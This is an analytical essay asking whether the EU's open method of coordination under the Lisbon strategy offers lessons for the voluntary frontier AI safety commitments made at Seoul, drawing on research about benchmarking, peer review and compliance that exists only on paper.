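# Does governance by benchmarking and peer review work for frontier AI safety commitments?

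## What is governance by benchmarking and peer review, and do AI safety commitments fit the description?

Governance by benchmarking and peer review is a way of steering governments, companies or other bodies that are hard to compel. The participants agree on shared goals, report on their own progress and accept comparison with one another. Those who fall behind face criticism and advice, but no legal penalty. Political scientists call this kind of steering soft governance. The best-studied example is the open method of coordination (OMC), which the European Union tried out on national employment policies from 1997 and named at a summit in Lisbon in March 2000. The OMC was the main instrument of the Lisbon strategy, a ten-year programme to raise growth, employment and research spending. The strategy missed its main targets.

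The companies that build the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models, now each write and publish their own safety framework. The framework explains how the company will assess severe risks from its models, such as help with making a biological weapon, and what it will do about them. Each company then applies its own framework and reports on how that went.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. Much therefore depends on whether companies act differently because of commitments they write, apply and report on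 themselves. Europe used a similar approach with its governments for more than a decade, and researchers studied it closely.

### How the European method works

The European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* from Lisbon, the official record of what the heads of government agreed there, list the elements of the method: common guidelines with timetables, indicators for comparing countries, national targets and measures, and periodic monitoring and peer review. In employment policy, where the method started, one round took a year. *Beyond the Community Method* (Schäfer, 2004) describes the steps. Governments first agreed on employment guidelines, working from proposals by the European Commission, the EU's executive. Each government then wrote a national action plan for pursuing them. The Commission drafted an assessment of the plans and the policies behind them, and published it jointly with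 the Council, where national ministers sit. The Council could then give a government a country-specific recommendation, which was non-binding advice on a weak point in its policy. The heads of government reviewed the joint report and changed the guidelines where they saw a need, and the next round began.

Governments that ignored the advice paid no fine, but they had put their plans in writing. The Commission hoped to gain some influence by reminding reluctant governments of those plans.

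Benchmarking means comparing participants on common indicators, often against a target or the best performer. At Lisbon the heads of government noted an average employment rate of 61% and aimed to get as close as possible to 70% by 2010. They also invited each country to consider a national target that reflected its starting point. Rodrigues, who had coordinated the summit as an adviser to the Portuguese prime minister, explained in *The Open Method of Coordination as a New Governance Tool* (2001) that states should share a yardstick but have different targets, so that monitoring could concentrate on relative progress. Governments soon adopted 35 common indicators covering employment, economic reform, innovation and social cohesion. Peer review means that participants of the same kind examine each other's conduct. It allowed officials from different capitals to question each other's plans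 and borrow what seemed to work.

EU governments can pass binding laws together, but they turned to benchmarking and peer review in employment and social policy because the EU had little power to legislate there, its members ran very different welfare systems, and they disagreed. When leaders met in Luxembourg in 1997 to discuss unemployment, they already had common targets for inflation, deficits and debt. Rodrigues recalled that they could not agree on a matching target for unemployment, so they adopted qualitative guidelines instead.

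Schäfer gave a less favourable account of the same events, in which governments needed to show voters that they cared about unemployment but did not want to give Brussels more power. Conservative governments in Britain, France and Germany opposed even a weak employment chapter in the EU treaty. Elections in 1997 replaced the British and French governments, and Germany then gave way on condition that the Commission gained very little power. The Commission pushed for clear numerical targets but did not get them. On this account, governments would not have reached an agreement that included sanctions.

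The method was modelled partly on the process for joining the euro. Countries that wanted to join also submitted to yearly progress reports without any threat of punishment, but those that met the criteria could expect membership. The employment strategy copied the reporting but offered no comparable reward.

*The Open Method of Coordination* (Kröger, 2009), a review of the research, lists the arguments of soft law's defenders: it leaves room for national differences, is easier to negotiate, avoids deadlock, and is easy to revise when nobody is sure what works. Critics reply that it cannot secure compliance or stop a race to the bottom, and that it helps governments avoid blame. Some scholars regard the whole procedure as cheap talk. Most of these arguments apply almost unchanged to AI, especially those about uncertainty and races to the bottom.

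### How promises without penalties could change behaviour

Early researchers hoped mainly that officials who regularly compared policies would learn which ones worked and adopt them.

Fear of a bad reputation is a cruder motive. Once performance figures circulate, a government near the bottom is under pressure to explain its results. Rodrigues insisted that the purpose was never to rank member states overall, but Schäfer found that the Commission and a committee of employment officials soon ranked them implicitly and increasingly used "naming and shaming".

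The method can also help reformers inside a participant. *The Open Method of Coordination as a 'two-level game'* describes governments and non-governmental groups that try to shape the European objectives and then use them selectively in arguments at home. A safety team at an AI company might similarly cite a published commitment when arguing with colleagues who want to release models sooner.

The shadow of law is the credible prospect of binding rules if voluntary action fails. Héritier and Eckert (2007), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. Once the firms had averted legislation, they faced only a weak threat of it while carrying out their agreements.

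All of these can fail and still leave a full set of documents behind. The result is called paper compliance, where a participant meets a commitment in documents without making the change in conduct that the commitment was for. It is easy to mistake for success. In 2001 Rodrigues offered the national action plans of all the member states as proof that the employment strategy was giving encouraging results. But the procedure requires a plan, and a government can write one without altering a single programme. Governments' own accounts are not a safe guide either. Kröger pointed out that governments may credit European pressure for reforms that were already under way or, to look sovereign, deny an influence that was crucial.

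### What the companies signed in Seoul

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) places the Seoul text among several voluntary arrangements on AI, including the earlier commitments that the White House secured in 2023 and a Canadian code of conduct. It treats the EU's AI Act as the clear counterexample.

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI) and seven from elsewhere (Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates,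 Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China). According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

The official text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs and a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The main duties are these:

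- The company assesses the risks of its frontier models across their whole life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It explains how it chose them, gives examples, and monitors how close its models are.
- It continues to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme case, where no mitigation can achieve that, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.
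- It assigns roles and sufficient resources to keeping these promises.
- It tells the public how it is carrying them out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. It shares more detail with trusted parties such as its home government, again "as appropriate".

The promise to stop is the strongest commitment in the text, but its breach would be the hardest to detect, because the company sets the threshold, runs the assessment and decides whether its mitigations suffice. A company could keep the promise for years without ever meeting the condition that triggers it, either because its models are safe or because it set the threshold high. The text offers some protection against the second possibility. Outside parties, including governments where appropriate, should have a say in the thresholds, and according to a note, it should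 be possible to tell whether a model has breached one.

Other phrases are looser. Companies must explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company can comply by stating that it involves none of them. The definition of frontier AI covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory with less advanced models could argue that the commitments don't apply to it. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. Defenders of the European method made much the same case for allowing revisions.

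Some of these duties concern documents, and anyone can check online whether a framework exists and contains thresholds. Others concern conduct, such as testing a model properly during training or giving safety staff the resources they need. These are much harder to check from outside, so they are the duties companies are most likely to meet only on paper. Several supporters of the commitments expected regulation as well. In the government's press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called the commitments a foundation for domestic regulation.

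### What a safety framework contains

METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, the year before the Seoul summit. The first company piloted one in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

A typical framework is a chain of if-then rules. The company begins with threat models, which are plausible paths from a model's abilities to a disaster. The most common ones involve biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. For each path, the company derives a threshold, usually a level of capability. It tests its models against the threshold at set times, and a model that reaches it must have the safeguards the framework specifies. Some safeguards protect the model's weights (the numbers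 that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) from theft, and others keep users from drawing out the dangerous ability.

The version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined ties safeguards to capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic relevant training, in creating a known threat. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development.

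The frameworks differ more than their common label suggests. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine define capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven promise tests that bring out a model's full abilities, which is a worrying gap because a less thorough test can make a dangerous model appear to be below a threshold. Cohere's framework hardly deals with catastrophe and concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

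Even companies that worry about the same disaster measure the risk differently. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether a model's help to actors with low to medium resources would add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft's "High" level covers helping an expert with a novel threat or a moderately skilled person with a known one. Anthropic's lower threshold is met when a model significantly helps people with something like an undergraduate science degree both obtain and deploy a weapon. Each definition is reasonable enough, but a reader could not tell from them which of the four companies was closest to its limit.

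Europe had a milder form of this problem. Kröger noted that some governments insisted on national definitions of the indicators, which made comparison between countries impossible. Common indicators were still the norm there, whereas AI companies choose both their own indicators and their own targets.

### How closely the two methods match

| Step | Open method of coordination | AI safety commitments | What is missing |
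|---|---|---|---|
| Common guidelines | Governments adopt them on a proposal from the Commission and revise them regularly | The eight paragraphs agreed in Seoul | A common secretariat to draft, collect and follow up; a date for renewal |
| Participants' plans | Each government writes a national action plan | Each company writes a safety framework | A common format and a shared reporting calendar |
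| Indicators and targets | Common indicators, largely from official statistics; targets vary by country | Each company defines its own thresholds and tests | Agreed indicators; official statistics |
| Monitoring and peer review | Governments discuss each other's plans; the Commission and Council publish a joint assessment | Companies report on themselves; outside groups such as METR compare the documents | Regular review of companies by one another |
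| Recommendations | The Council can advise a named government on a weak point | None in the Seoul text | A body with a mandate to advise a named company |
| Next round | Governments amend the guidelines in the light of the reports | Each company revises its framework when it chooses, and should explain why | A common round in which all report and revise together |

The commitments most resemble the European method at the start of the cycle, where participants accept general goals and write plans. The later stages have fewer counterparts. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds. Under the companies' commitments, their own thresholds should align with relevant international agreements, so they could incorporate shared thresholds if governments produce them. The lack of a secretariat is a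 larger gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said in Seoul that it looked forward to helping turn the commitments into practice, but the text gives it no task and no authority over any signatory. By contrast, the Commission, though weak in employment policy, drafted the guidelines, proposed the indicators and wrote the first version of every assessment.

No published study appears to have applied the research on open coordination to AI companies, so the comparison is an untested analogy. It could fail because AI companies compete with each other. A labour ministry loses little when unemployment falls in a neighbouring country, but an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival that does not. Competitors also have reasons to hide what they know, and reasons unrelated to safety to criticise each other.

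Outcomes are also harder to measure for AI safety than for employment policy. Employment figures come out regularly, whether or not they favor the government. No comparable series exists for the catastrophes that safety frameworks aim to prevent, and a year without a catastrophe could be due to companies' care or to luck.

The law may make the AI case stronger than the open method in one respect. METR quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write and publish a framework and comply with it. The open method never legally required European governments to carry out their own action plans.

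## What did the Lisbon strategy set out to do, and how far short did it fall?

The heads of government who met in Lisbon in March 2000 believed Europe had its best economic outlook for a generation. The European Council set the EU the goal of becoming "the most competitive and dynamic knowledge-based economy in the world" within ten years, and considered average growth of around 3% a year realistic. Alongside the 70% employment target, it wanted more than 60% of women in work by 2010, up from 51%. It also wanted to halve the number of young people who left education with only lower-secondary schooling, and wanted an EU-wide patent to be available by the end of 2001.

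Later summits added more targets. In Stockholm in 2001, leaders set interim employment targets for 2005 and a 50% employment target for older workers. The second headline target, spending 3% of GDP on research and development, dates from the Barcelona summit of March 2002. There, the European Council (2002) conceded that progress had been too slow in some areas and said it wanted to simplify the strategy. It had little success, as Chiattelli, in *The Reform of the Lisbon Strategy's Governance Framework*, counted 28 main objectives, 120 sub-objectives and 117 indicators around the time of the mid-term review in 2005.

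### The results

The European Commission's *Lisbon Strategy evaluation document* (2010) acknowledged that the EU would miss both headline targets. Employment rose from 62% in 2000 to 66% in 2008, about half the distance to its target, then fell back in the financial crisis. Research spending rose from 1.82% of GDP to 1.9% before the crisis, about 7% of the distance to its target. Employment among women reached 59.1%, just short of the target, and employment among older workers reached 45.6%. The economy grew by around 3% in 2006 and 2007 but shrank by 4% in 2009. Governments had still not agreed on the patent.

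Governments only partly controlled the research target, because companies were supposed to provide two thirds of the money. Between 2000 and 2007, 20 member states raised the share of their budgets that went to research, but the EU total barely moved. Pisani-Ferry and Sapir (2006), in *Last exit to Lisbon*, also questioned whether a single percentage made sense. Finland already spent 3.5% of GDP and Malta 0.3%, and studies of growth suggested that research spending matters most for countries near the technological frontier. American states differ just as widely, from more than 5% in Massachusetts to 0.5% in Louisiana. A 3% target for the whole EU therefore gave Malta's government very little guidance.

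### What the Kok report found

In March 2004 the heads of government asked for an independent review chaired by Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister. The High Level Group's *Facing the challenge* (2004), usually called the Kok report, came out that November. The group accepted that governments had been unlucky, because share prices collapsed soon after the Lisbon summit and the American and European economies then slowed. But it found that many governments had not taken the agreed measures seriously enough.

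It blamed an overloaded agenda, poor coordination, conflicting priorities and, above all, a lack of political will. It described Lisbon as "about everything and thus about nothing", with responsibility spread so widely that nobody took it. It also found that the open method had "fallen far short of expectations" and that little or nothing happened where governments did not engage seriously with benchmarking.

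The group made much the same complaint about binding law as about soft law. The Lisbon strategy also relied on directives, which are EU laws that each government must write into national law ("transpose") by a deadline. Governments had agreed to transpose 98.5% of the directives on the internal market, but only five countries had exceeded that target. Some of the national laws departed from the original directive or were needlessly complicated. Collignon, Dehousse and colleagues reported in *The Lisbon strategy and the open method of co-ordination* that member states had transposed only 58.3% of the 40 Lisbon directives due by the end of 2004. Only seven of the 40 had been correctly implemented by every member state. France, Germany and Greece had the worst records, with rates between 35% and 42%.

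The High Level Group concluded that legislation and the open method both depended heavily on political will. But a directive remains binding on a government that implements it late, and the Commission can take that government to court, whereas a government can ignore a guideline year after year. Chiattelli pointed out that the EU had adopted almost all the internal-market laws it announced in 2000, while coordinating national policies had achieved far less, and blamed the softness of the method. This comparison is unfair to the open method, because governments tended to legislate together where they already agreed and to use the open method for the harder cases where they did not. Collignon and colleagues found faster progress wherever national preferences were similar.

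### The league table that governments did not want

The High Level Group proposed more peer pressure. More than a hundred indicators were in use, so almost every country could come top of something and nobody felt much pressure to improve. The group wanted to concentrate on 14 indicators that governments had already approved, including GDP per head, employment, research spending, the risk of poverty and greenhouse gas emissions. Each year the Commission would rank all 25 member states on them "in the most public manner possible", praising those that did well and castigating those that did badly. New member states that started from a low base would get credit for progress even if they remained far from the targets.

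A country's place in the table would have depended heavily on whether the table ranked current performance or improvement. According to figures in the group's annex, Denmark had the highest employment rate of the 15 older members in 2003, at 75.1%, but also the worst trend, as its rate had fallen by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year since 1999. Spain's rate was fourth from the bottom, at 59.7%, but had risen fastest, by an average of 1.5 points a year.

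The Dutch prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende, called the report an excellent contribution. Others disliked the shaming. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, reportedly called it "political suicide", according to Carter's story for the news site EUobserver, *Gemengde reacties op rapport-Kok inzake toestand van "Lissabon"*. The Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, preferred to compare the EU as a whole with India, China and the United States, which would have avoided singling out individual governments.

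In February 2005, a new Commission under José Manuel Barroso published a plan to relaunch the strategy. The plan gave up the ambition of becoming the world's most dynamic economy by 2010, as DW's *EU Outlines New Business-Friendly Vision* (2005) noted. It also left out the league table. Kok's group had proposed three changes to how the strategy was run. According to Pisani-Ferry and Sapir, the Commission accepted two of them, national programmes debated at home and an EU budget that reflected the strategy's priorities, but firmly rejected the third, naming and shaming. It almost abandoned benchmarking as well. Governments then turned down a large increase in EU research funding, so by early 2006 only the national programmes were left. The EU did later earmark some €228 billion of its regional funds for investment in growth.

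Other forms of peer pressure weakened too. Chiattelli described a shift from joint scrutiny by all the governments to private talks between the Commission and each one. The new national programmes covered what a government planned to do over the next three years but had no section on what it had already done. The Commission proposed no country-specific recommendations on them in 2006.

Pisani-Ferry and Sapir thought the large countries, above all France and Germany, were probably the reason. Both countries had just succeeded in loosening the EU's rules on government deficits and did not want another source of criticism. This is an inference, but it fits Schröder's reported remark.

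The Commission gave a different explanation. *Commission offers 'fair and frank' assessment of national reform programmes*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, quotes its refusal in January 2006 to take a "Eurovision song contest approach" and rank the programmes. The Commission argued that shaming could work for simple facts, such as whether a government had transposed a law it had agreed to, but that countries started from different positions and faced different problems. That is a reasonable objection to ranking plans, but Kok's group had proposed ranking countries on published statistics, and the Commission could have allowed for different starting positions by ranking improvement. Mario Monti, a former commissioner, regretted the decision. Agence Europe (2005) reported his view that public scoreboards had been very useful in advancing the internal market. They may well have helped,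 but governments were still transposing directives late.

The relaunch relied instead on national "ownership", the hope that governments would pursue reforms more seriously if they designed them at home. Barroso said that the existence of 25 national programmes spoke volumes about a new level of commitment, as CORDIS's *Commission tells Member States it's time to back up solid reform programmes* reported. Rodrigues had made a similar claim for the national action plans of 2001. Pisani-Ferry and Sapir looked for other signs of commitment and found few:

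- Only 11 of the 25 governments had put a member of the government in charge of the strategy, as the Commission had asked. Most left it to civil servants.
- Nine had not involved their parliaments even at committee level.
- Eighteen gave no indication of how they would follow up their programmes.
- Of the 19 countries that fell short of the target for older workers, only seven set a national target of their own. On research spending, 18 of 23 did so.

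They suspected that several programmes simply repackaged existing measures.

The Commission could have published the league table without asking, since the figures were public and no rule gave Schröder or anyone else a formal veto. But it needed national governments to adopt its proposals and carry out the strategy, so the countries with most to fear from a ranking had influence over the body that would publish it. Governments were also poor critics of each other because, as Collignon and colleagues explained, each feared making enemies and being criticised in turn in areas where it lagged. National officials were both checking and being checked, and they sometimes colluded to evade what they had agreed.

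AI companies would have similar influence over any review run by an industry body they belong to, though not over outside groups such as METR.

### What the Commission concluded in 2010

Some of the pressure returned in 2007, when the Council began to issue yearly country-specific recommendations covering all economic and employment policy. The European Commission later counted these among the strategy's successes. In some countries, governments used them to build domestic pressure for reform, pointing out that others were tackling the same problems. Elsewhere they led to no political debate or effective follow-up. Some recommendations were so general that a government could hardly tell how to comply. On this evidence, the recommendations helped governments that already wanted to act. That was useful, but well short of what Kok's group had hoped for, which was to embarrass reluctant governments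 into acting.

The national programmes were just as uneven. Several governments used them to bring ministries together, often for the first time, and set out ambitious reforms. Others wrote vague descriptions that lacked the backing of their cabinets and parliaments. The evaluation found that most member states had used the open method "as a reporting device rather than one of policy development", which is close to an official admission that they complied only on paper.

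Learning from other countries seemed to work better when the aim was clear and measurable, and when it involved both technical experts, who could adapt a policy to local conditions, and politicians, who could get it adopted. The evaluation offered this as an impression and did not test it against cases where those conditions were missing. One clear, measurable aim was to let people set up a business within a week. By 2010 the EU average for starting a private limited company was down to eight days, at a cost of €417. It probably also helped that governments write the rules for registering a company, whereas they cannot order companies to spend more on research. Commission staff wrote the evaluation, and the Commission had helped to run the programme, so the criticisms are more convincing than the praise.

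### Why the totals cannot settle whether the method worked

Tilford and Whyte (2010), in *The Lisbon scorecard X*, concluded that the Lisbon strategy had failed to deliver what it promised. They blamed half-hearted commitment to reform and called for public rankings in its successor. A few weeks earlier, the European Commission had argued that inferring failure from missed targets was too simplistic.

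The Commission was right on that narrow point. Governments chose the original targets at the top of a boom, and the financial crisis struck before the deadline. The EU also grew from 15 members to 27, and the 2004 enlargement lowered its average employment rate by almost 1.5 percentage points by adding countries with lower rates. This made a target chosen for 15 countries harder to reach, though it does not distort the rise from 62% to 66%, because the Commission's series covers all 27 countries from the start. A programme can also do some good while missing an overambitious target.

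Rising employment is equally weak evidence in the method's favour. Employment had been growing since the mid-1990s, before the Lisbon summit. About 9.5 million jobs appeared between 2005 and 2008, but the economy was expanding and the relaunch had already removed much of the peer pressure. The European Commission argued that the business cycle could not explain everything, because unemployment fell by 28% in those years, wages did not surge as they usually do in a boom, and employment had risen for an unusually long time. These are decent reasons to think that labour market reforms mattered, but they do not show that governments made the reforms because of the open method. The Commission itself conceded that it could not always demonstrate a causal link between the reforms and the results.

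Every member state took part in the Lisbon strategy, so there is no comparison group among them, and the United States is a poor substitute. According to the High Level Group, the employment rate of the 15 older members rose by an average of 0.5 points a year between 1999 and 2003, while the American rate fell by 0.7. Over the same period, output per worker grew by 1.9% a year in the United States and by 0.7% in the 15 older members. Lisbon looks like a success on employment and a failure on productivity, but neither comparison isolates the effect of benchmarking or peer review. Better evidence has to come from individual policies, where researchers can check whether a government changed its policy and whether European advice contributed to the change.

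## Did open coordination change what European governments did?

Researchers have studied the effects of open coordination mostly in employment policy, where it was most developed. European governments launched the European Employment Strategy (EES) in 1997. It urged them to focus less on paying unemployment benefits and more on getting people into jobs or training, an approach called activation. Many governments moved in that direction. The EES probably contributed a little, mainly in countries where officials, parties or interest groups already wanted the change. It had little influence on governments that did not want to change.

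### Three views of the same method

In 2009, Kröger found researchers divided into roughly three groups. The first, which included Jonathan Zeitlin, Martin Heidenreich and David Trubek, asked whether the open method led governments to change their policies, mainly by learning from each other. Trubek also saw a role for pressure on poor performers.

Case studies gave this group some support. *Convergence and Europeanisation* (van Vliet, 2011) reports broad agreement among them that the EES strengthened the emphasis on activation, although much more in some countries and years than in others. Zeitlin (2009) counted mutual learning "among the most widely attested findings" about the method's influence on governments.

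The second group expected the method to produce little but talk, because governments had agreed on vague aims that bound nobody. Kröger places Idema and Kelemen, Martin Lodge, and Andrew Moravcsik in this group, and quotes Moravcsik's view that there was "little evidence that any of this matters for policy outcomes".

Critics in the third group thought the method did influence governments, but for the worse. In their view, it favoured competitiveness and a larger supply of workers, and it encouraged countries such as Germany and France to unlearn their traditional welfare model. Radulova, one of the researchers in Kröger's collection, gave childcare as an example. European debate had linked childcare to gender equality before the EES, which presented it more narrowly as a way to get more mothers into jobs. Büchs, another contributor, argued that the method might even help governments cut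 welfare.

The last two groups cannot both be right about the same policy, since one says the method changes nothing and the other says it dismantles the welfare state. But some of the disagreement is about values. Kröger observed that researchers judged the method by what they thought it was for, and they had quite different ideas about that. A government that pushes unemployed people into work sooner has followed the employment guidelines, whether or not a researcher thinks those people are better off. So it helps to ask first whether governments changed their policies at all.

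### What happened to spending

Case studies describe a few countries closely, but they cannot easily show how common an effect was. Van Vliet and Ferry Koster therefore tested the main finding on yearly figures from 22 rich countries between 1985 and 2005. Their study appeared as a journal article, *Europeanization and the political economy of active labour market policies* (2011), and as a chapter of van Vliet's book. Fifteen of the countries were EU members, which they treated as subject to the EES from 1998. The other seven, including the United States, Japan and Norway, gave a rough idea of how activation was changing without it. The analysis also controlled for unemployment, national income, budget deficits, the parties in government and lasting differences between countries.

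Van Vliet and Koster found that under the EES, countries devoted 1.79 percentage points more of their labour market spending to activation than they otherwise would have. This implied about €814 million more for activation in Germany and about €228 million more in the Netherlands. Though these sums are substantial, the shift in priorities was small, because the average country already spent about 40% of its labour market budget on activation. Preparing for the euro, which forced governments to control their deficits, was associated with a 1.96-point drop in activation's share, so the two European influences roughly cancelled each other out.

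The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 1.00 point. It is statistically significant at the 5% level only because van Vliet and Koster used a one-sided test for a positive effect. The main analysis found no significant effect on activation spending per unemployed person, though a second analysis, of yearly changes, found a weak one. The EES variable is simply off before 1998 and on for all EU members afterwards, so the estimated effect would include the effect of anything else that happened to EU countries in those years and that the other controls missed.

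Comparing EU members with one another partly avoids this problem, because some took part in the EES more actively than others. Countries that attended more peer reviews on activation spent a slightly larger share on it the next year, about 0.2 points more per review. This result is weaker still, with a standard error of 0.12. Van Vliet and Koster also acknowledged that governments already interested in activation may have attended more often.

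The Council's recommendations had no detectable benefit. Countries that received more of them spent a smaller share on activation, most likely because the Council advised countries that lagged behind more often. Greece received 24 recommendations on activation between 2000 and 2004, more than any other member, and its activation share fell from 37% in 2000 to 14% in 2005.

Paetzold and van Vliet (2012), in *Convergence without hard criteria*, examined the other half of the EES's message, that generous benefits could discourage people from working. In the same 22 countries from 1985 to 2009, they found that spending on unemployment benefits converged both inside and outside the EES, but faster among participants. Other things being equal, about 5% of the gap between high and low spenders closed each year outside the EES, compared with about 12% among participants.

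Paetzold and van Vliet had also expected the EES to make benefits less generous overall, but if anything, participants increased their spending on benefits more than other countries did. They suspected that southern European countries, which started with meagre benefits and were catching up, had hidden the effect. When they limited the EES measure to northern members, the estimated effect on spending became negative. Their explanation is sensible, but it deserves less confidence because they arrived at it after the original test had failed.

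Recommendations were linked somewhat more closely to reform here than in the study of activation. Germany received six on its benefit system between 2000 and 2004, while Ireland and Portugal received none. Over three-year periods, countries with more recommendations reduced benefit spending per unemployed person by more, and also reduced the share of former income that benefits replaced. The year-by-year figures showed no clear link. Paetzold and van Vliet concluded that there was "at most a weak systematic relationship" between the EES and benefit reforms. The share of income that benefits replaced fell by 5.0 percentage points in the 15 EU countries between 1985 and 2009 and by 4.3 points in the other seven countries, so most of the decline can be explained without European coordination.

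Paetzold and van Vliet suggested that recommendations may have affected benefits but not activation because politicians have more use for outside support when a reform is unpopular. Few voters object to more training, but many object to lower benefits. The German government cited the EES guidelines in defence of Hartz IV, a reform that tightened support for the unemployed and put them under more pressure to take jobs. If this explanation is right, it lends some support to the third group of researchers, because the EES helped the German government with a reform that it already wanted but found hard to sell to voters.

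### Counting reforms in ten countries

Budgets are a crude measure, because a government can change its rules without spending more. Copeland and ter Haar (2011), in *The (In)Effectiveness of the European Employment Strategy*, counted reforms instead. They chose ten countries with different welfare systems, six of them older members (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK) and four that had joined in 2004 (the Czech Republic, Latvia, Poland and Slovenia). For each year from 2005 to 2009, they compared the reform programme that each government had sent to Brussels against seven of the employment guidelines. They recorded 1,051 activities and sorted them by how much change each one made.

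| Level | What the government did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lip service | Called an aim important but took no action | 165 |
| Preparatory activity | Set up a working group, proposed a programme or sent a bill to parliament | 370 |
| Parametric reform | Adjusted an existing policy, for instance a benefit level | 207 |
| Instrumental reform | Adopted a new policy, or replaced or abolished an old one | 309 |

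Only the last two levels involved a change in policy. They contain 516 reforms, just under half of the total, and more than half of those (264) were laws or other binding measures. This is a lot of activity for a supposedly ineffective procedure, but minor and major adjustments within the same level count the same. France had 99 reforms and Germany 22, partly because Germany had carried out its Hartz reforms of the employment services before the study began.

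Governments reform their labour markets all the time, so Copeland and ter Haar tried to separate two kinds of response. In shallow voluntary compliance, a government acts on a European guideline that matches one of its existing priorities. For example, Latvia had a great deal of undeclared work, which its government had been trying to reduce throughout the period, and it accounted for 21 of the 66 reforms under the guideline on that problem. In deep voluntary compliance, a government acts on advice that changes its priorities. Only deep compliance would show that the EES had led a government to do something new.

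The test for deep compliance relied on the country-specific recommendations that the Council resumed in 2007. Across the ten countries, the recommendations and some related "focus areas" covered 61 topics, counting each country separately. Governments carried out at least one reform on 35 of them, or 57%.

Governments varied widely in how often they acted on the Council's recommendations. The UK acted on all three of its topics and Sweden on four of five, but the Czech Republic acted on three of nine and Germany on one of six. The Council advised the Czech government three years in a row to encourage training for older and low-skilled workers, but the researchers found no evidence that it did. The two countries with the fewest reforms overall were also the least responsive to recommendations.

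The 57% rate may include many topics that governments would have acted on anyway. Copeland and ter Haar did not calculate how often governments acted on topics in general, but their figures allow a rough check. The guidelines cover 25 topics, giving 250 combinations of country and topic. Governments carried out at least one reform in 156 of these (62%) over the five years. The recommendations did not obviously raise governments above their usual rate, though they may still have made some difference, since they covered only three years.

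Another problem is that governments could influence the recommendations they received. Copeland and ter Haar interviewed four anonymous EU officials about how the recommendations were written. Desk officers in the Commission's employment department drafted them. Colleagues then standardised the wording, taking care not to spell out how serious a problem was, and made sure that each country received a similar number. The Commission's central secretariat sent the drafts to the member states and opened talks with each government, which could ask for as many meetings as it liked. Governments also lobbied the secretariat through their missions in Brussels. The Council then adopted all the recommendations in one document, normally by consensus, which gave each government an informal veto over the recommendations it received.

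One official said that the agreed version of the recommendations was "always very different" from the first draft. Governments wanted recommendations that were few, simple and close to their existing plans, and some used them to support reforms they were already pursuing. A government that followed a recommendation may therefore have been following advice that it had helped to write. Governments were also treated equally, however active they were. France and the Netherlands, two of the most active countries, received 11 and 10 recommendations over three years, while Germany, the least active, received 12.

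The same governments also wrote the reform programmes from which Copeland and ter Haar took their data. Governments had reason to exaggerate, since a thin report invited criticism, and they often presented old national policies as responses to European ones. To allow for this, Copeland and ter Haar assumed that governments overstated their progress, counted each reform only in the year it happened, treated plans as preparatory at most, and checked each other's coding. These steps could filter out repetition and empty phrases, but they could not reveal a reform that a government had left out or one that was weaker in practice than in the report.

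A government could therefore help to choose its advice and then report on how well it had followed it. Copeland and ter Haar began by reporting substantial evidence of both kinds of compliance, but after the interviews they concluded that recommendations were "little more than an extension of shallow voluntary compliance". That seems right. These results come from their conference paper, which they later developed into a journal article with the title *A Toothless Bite?*

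Self-reports still show what a government claims, and whether it claims anything at all. The Czech and German results are fairly convincing because a government seldom hides a reform that would please its critics. Outsiders should read AI companies' accounts of their own safety work the same way, giving more weight to an admission or an obvious gap than to a claim of success.

### Austria and Ireland

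Tracing a decision from start to finish can help show whether open coordination caused it. *Money, votes or ‘good’ ideas?* (Weishaupt 2009) does this for activation and childcare policy in Austria and Ireland, using government documents, press reports and interviews with people involved.

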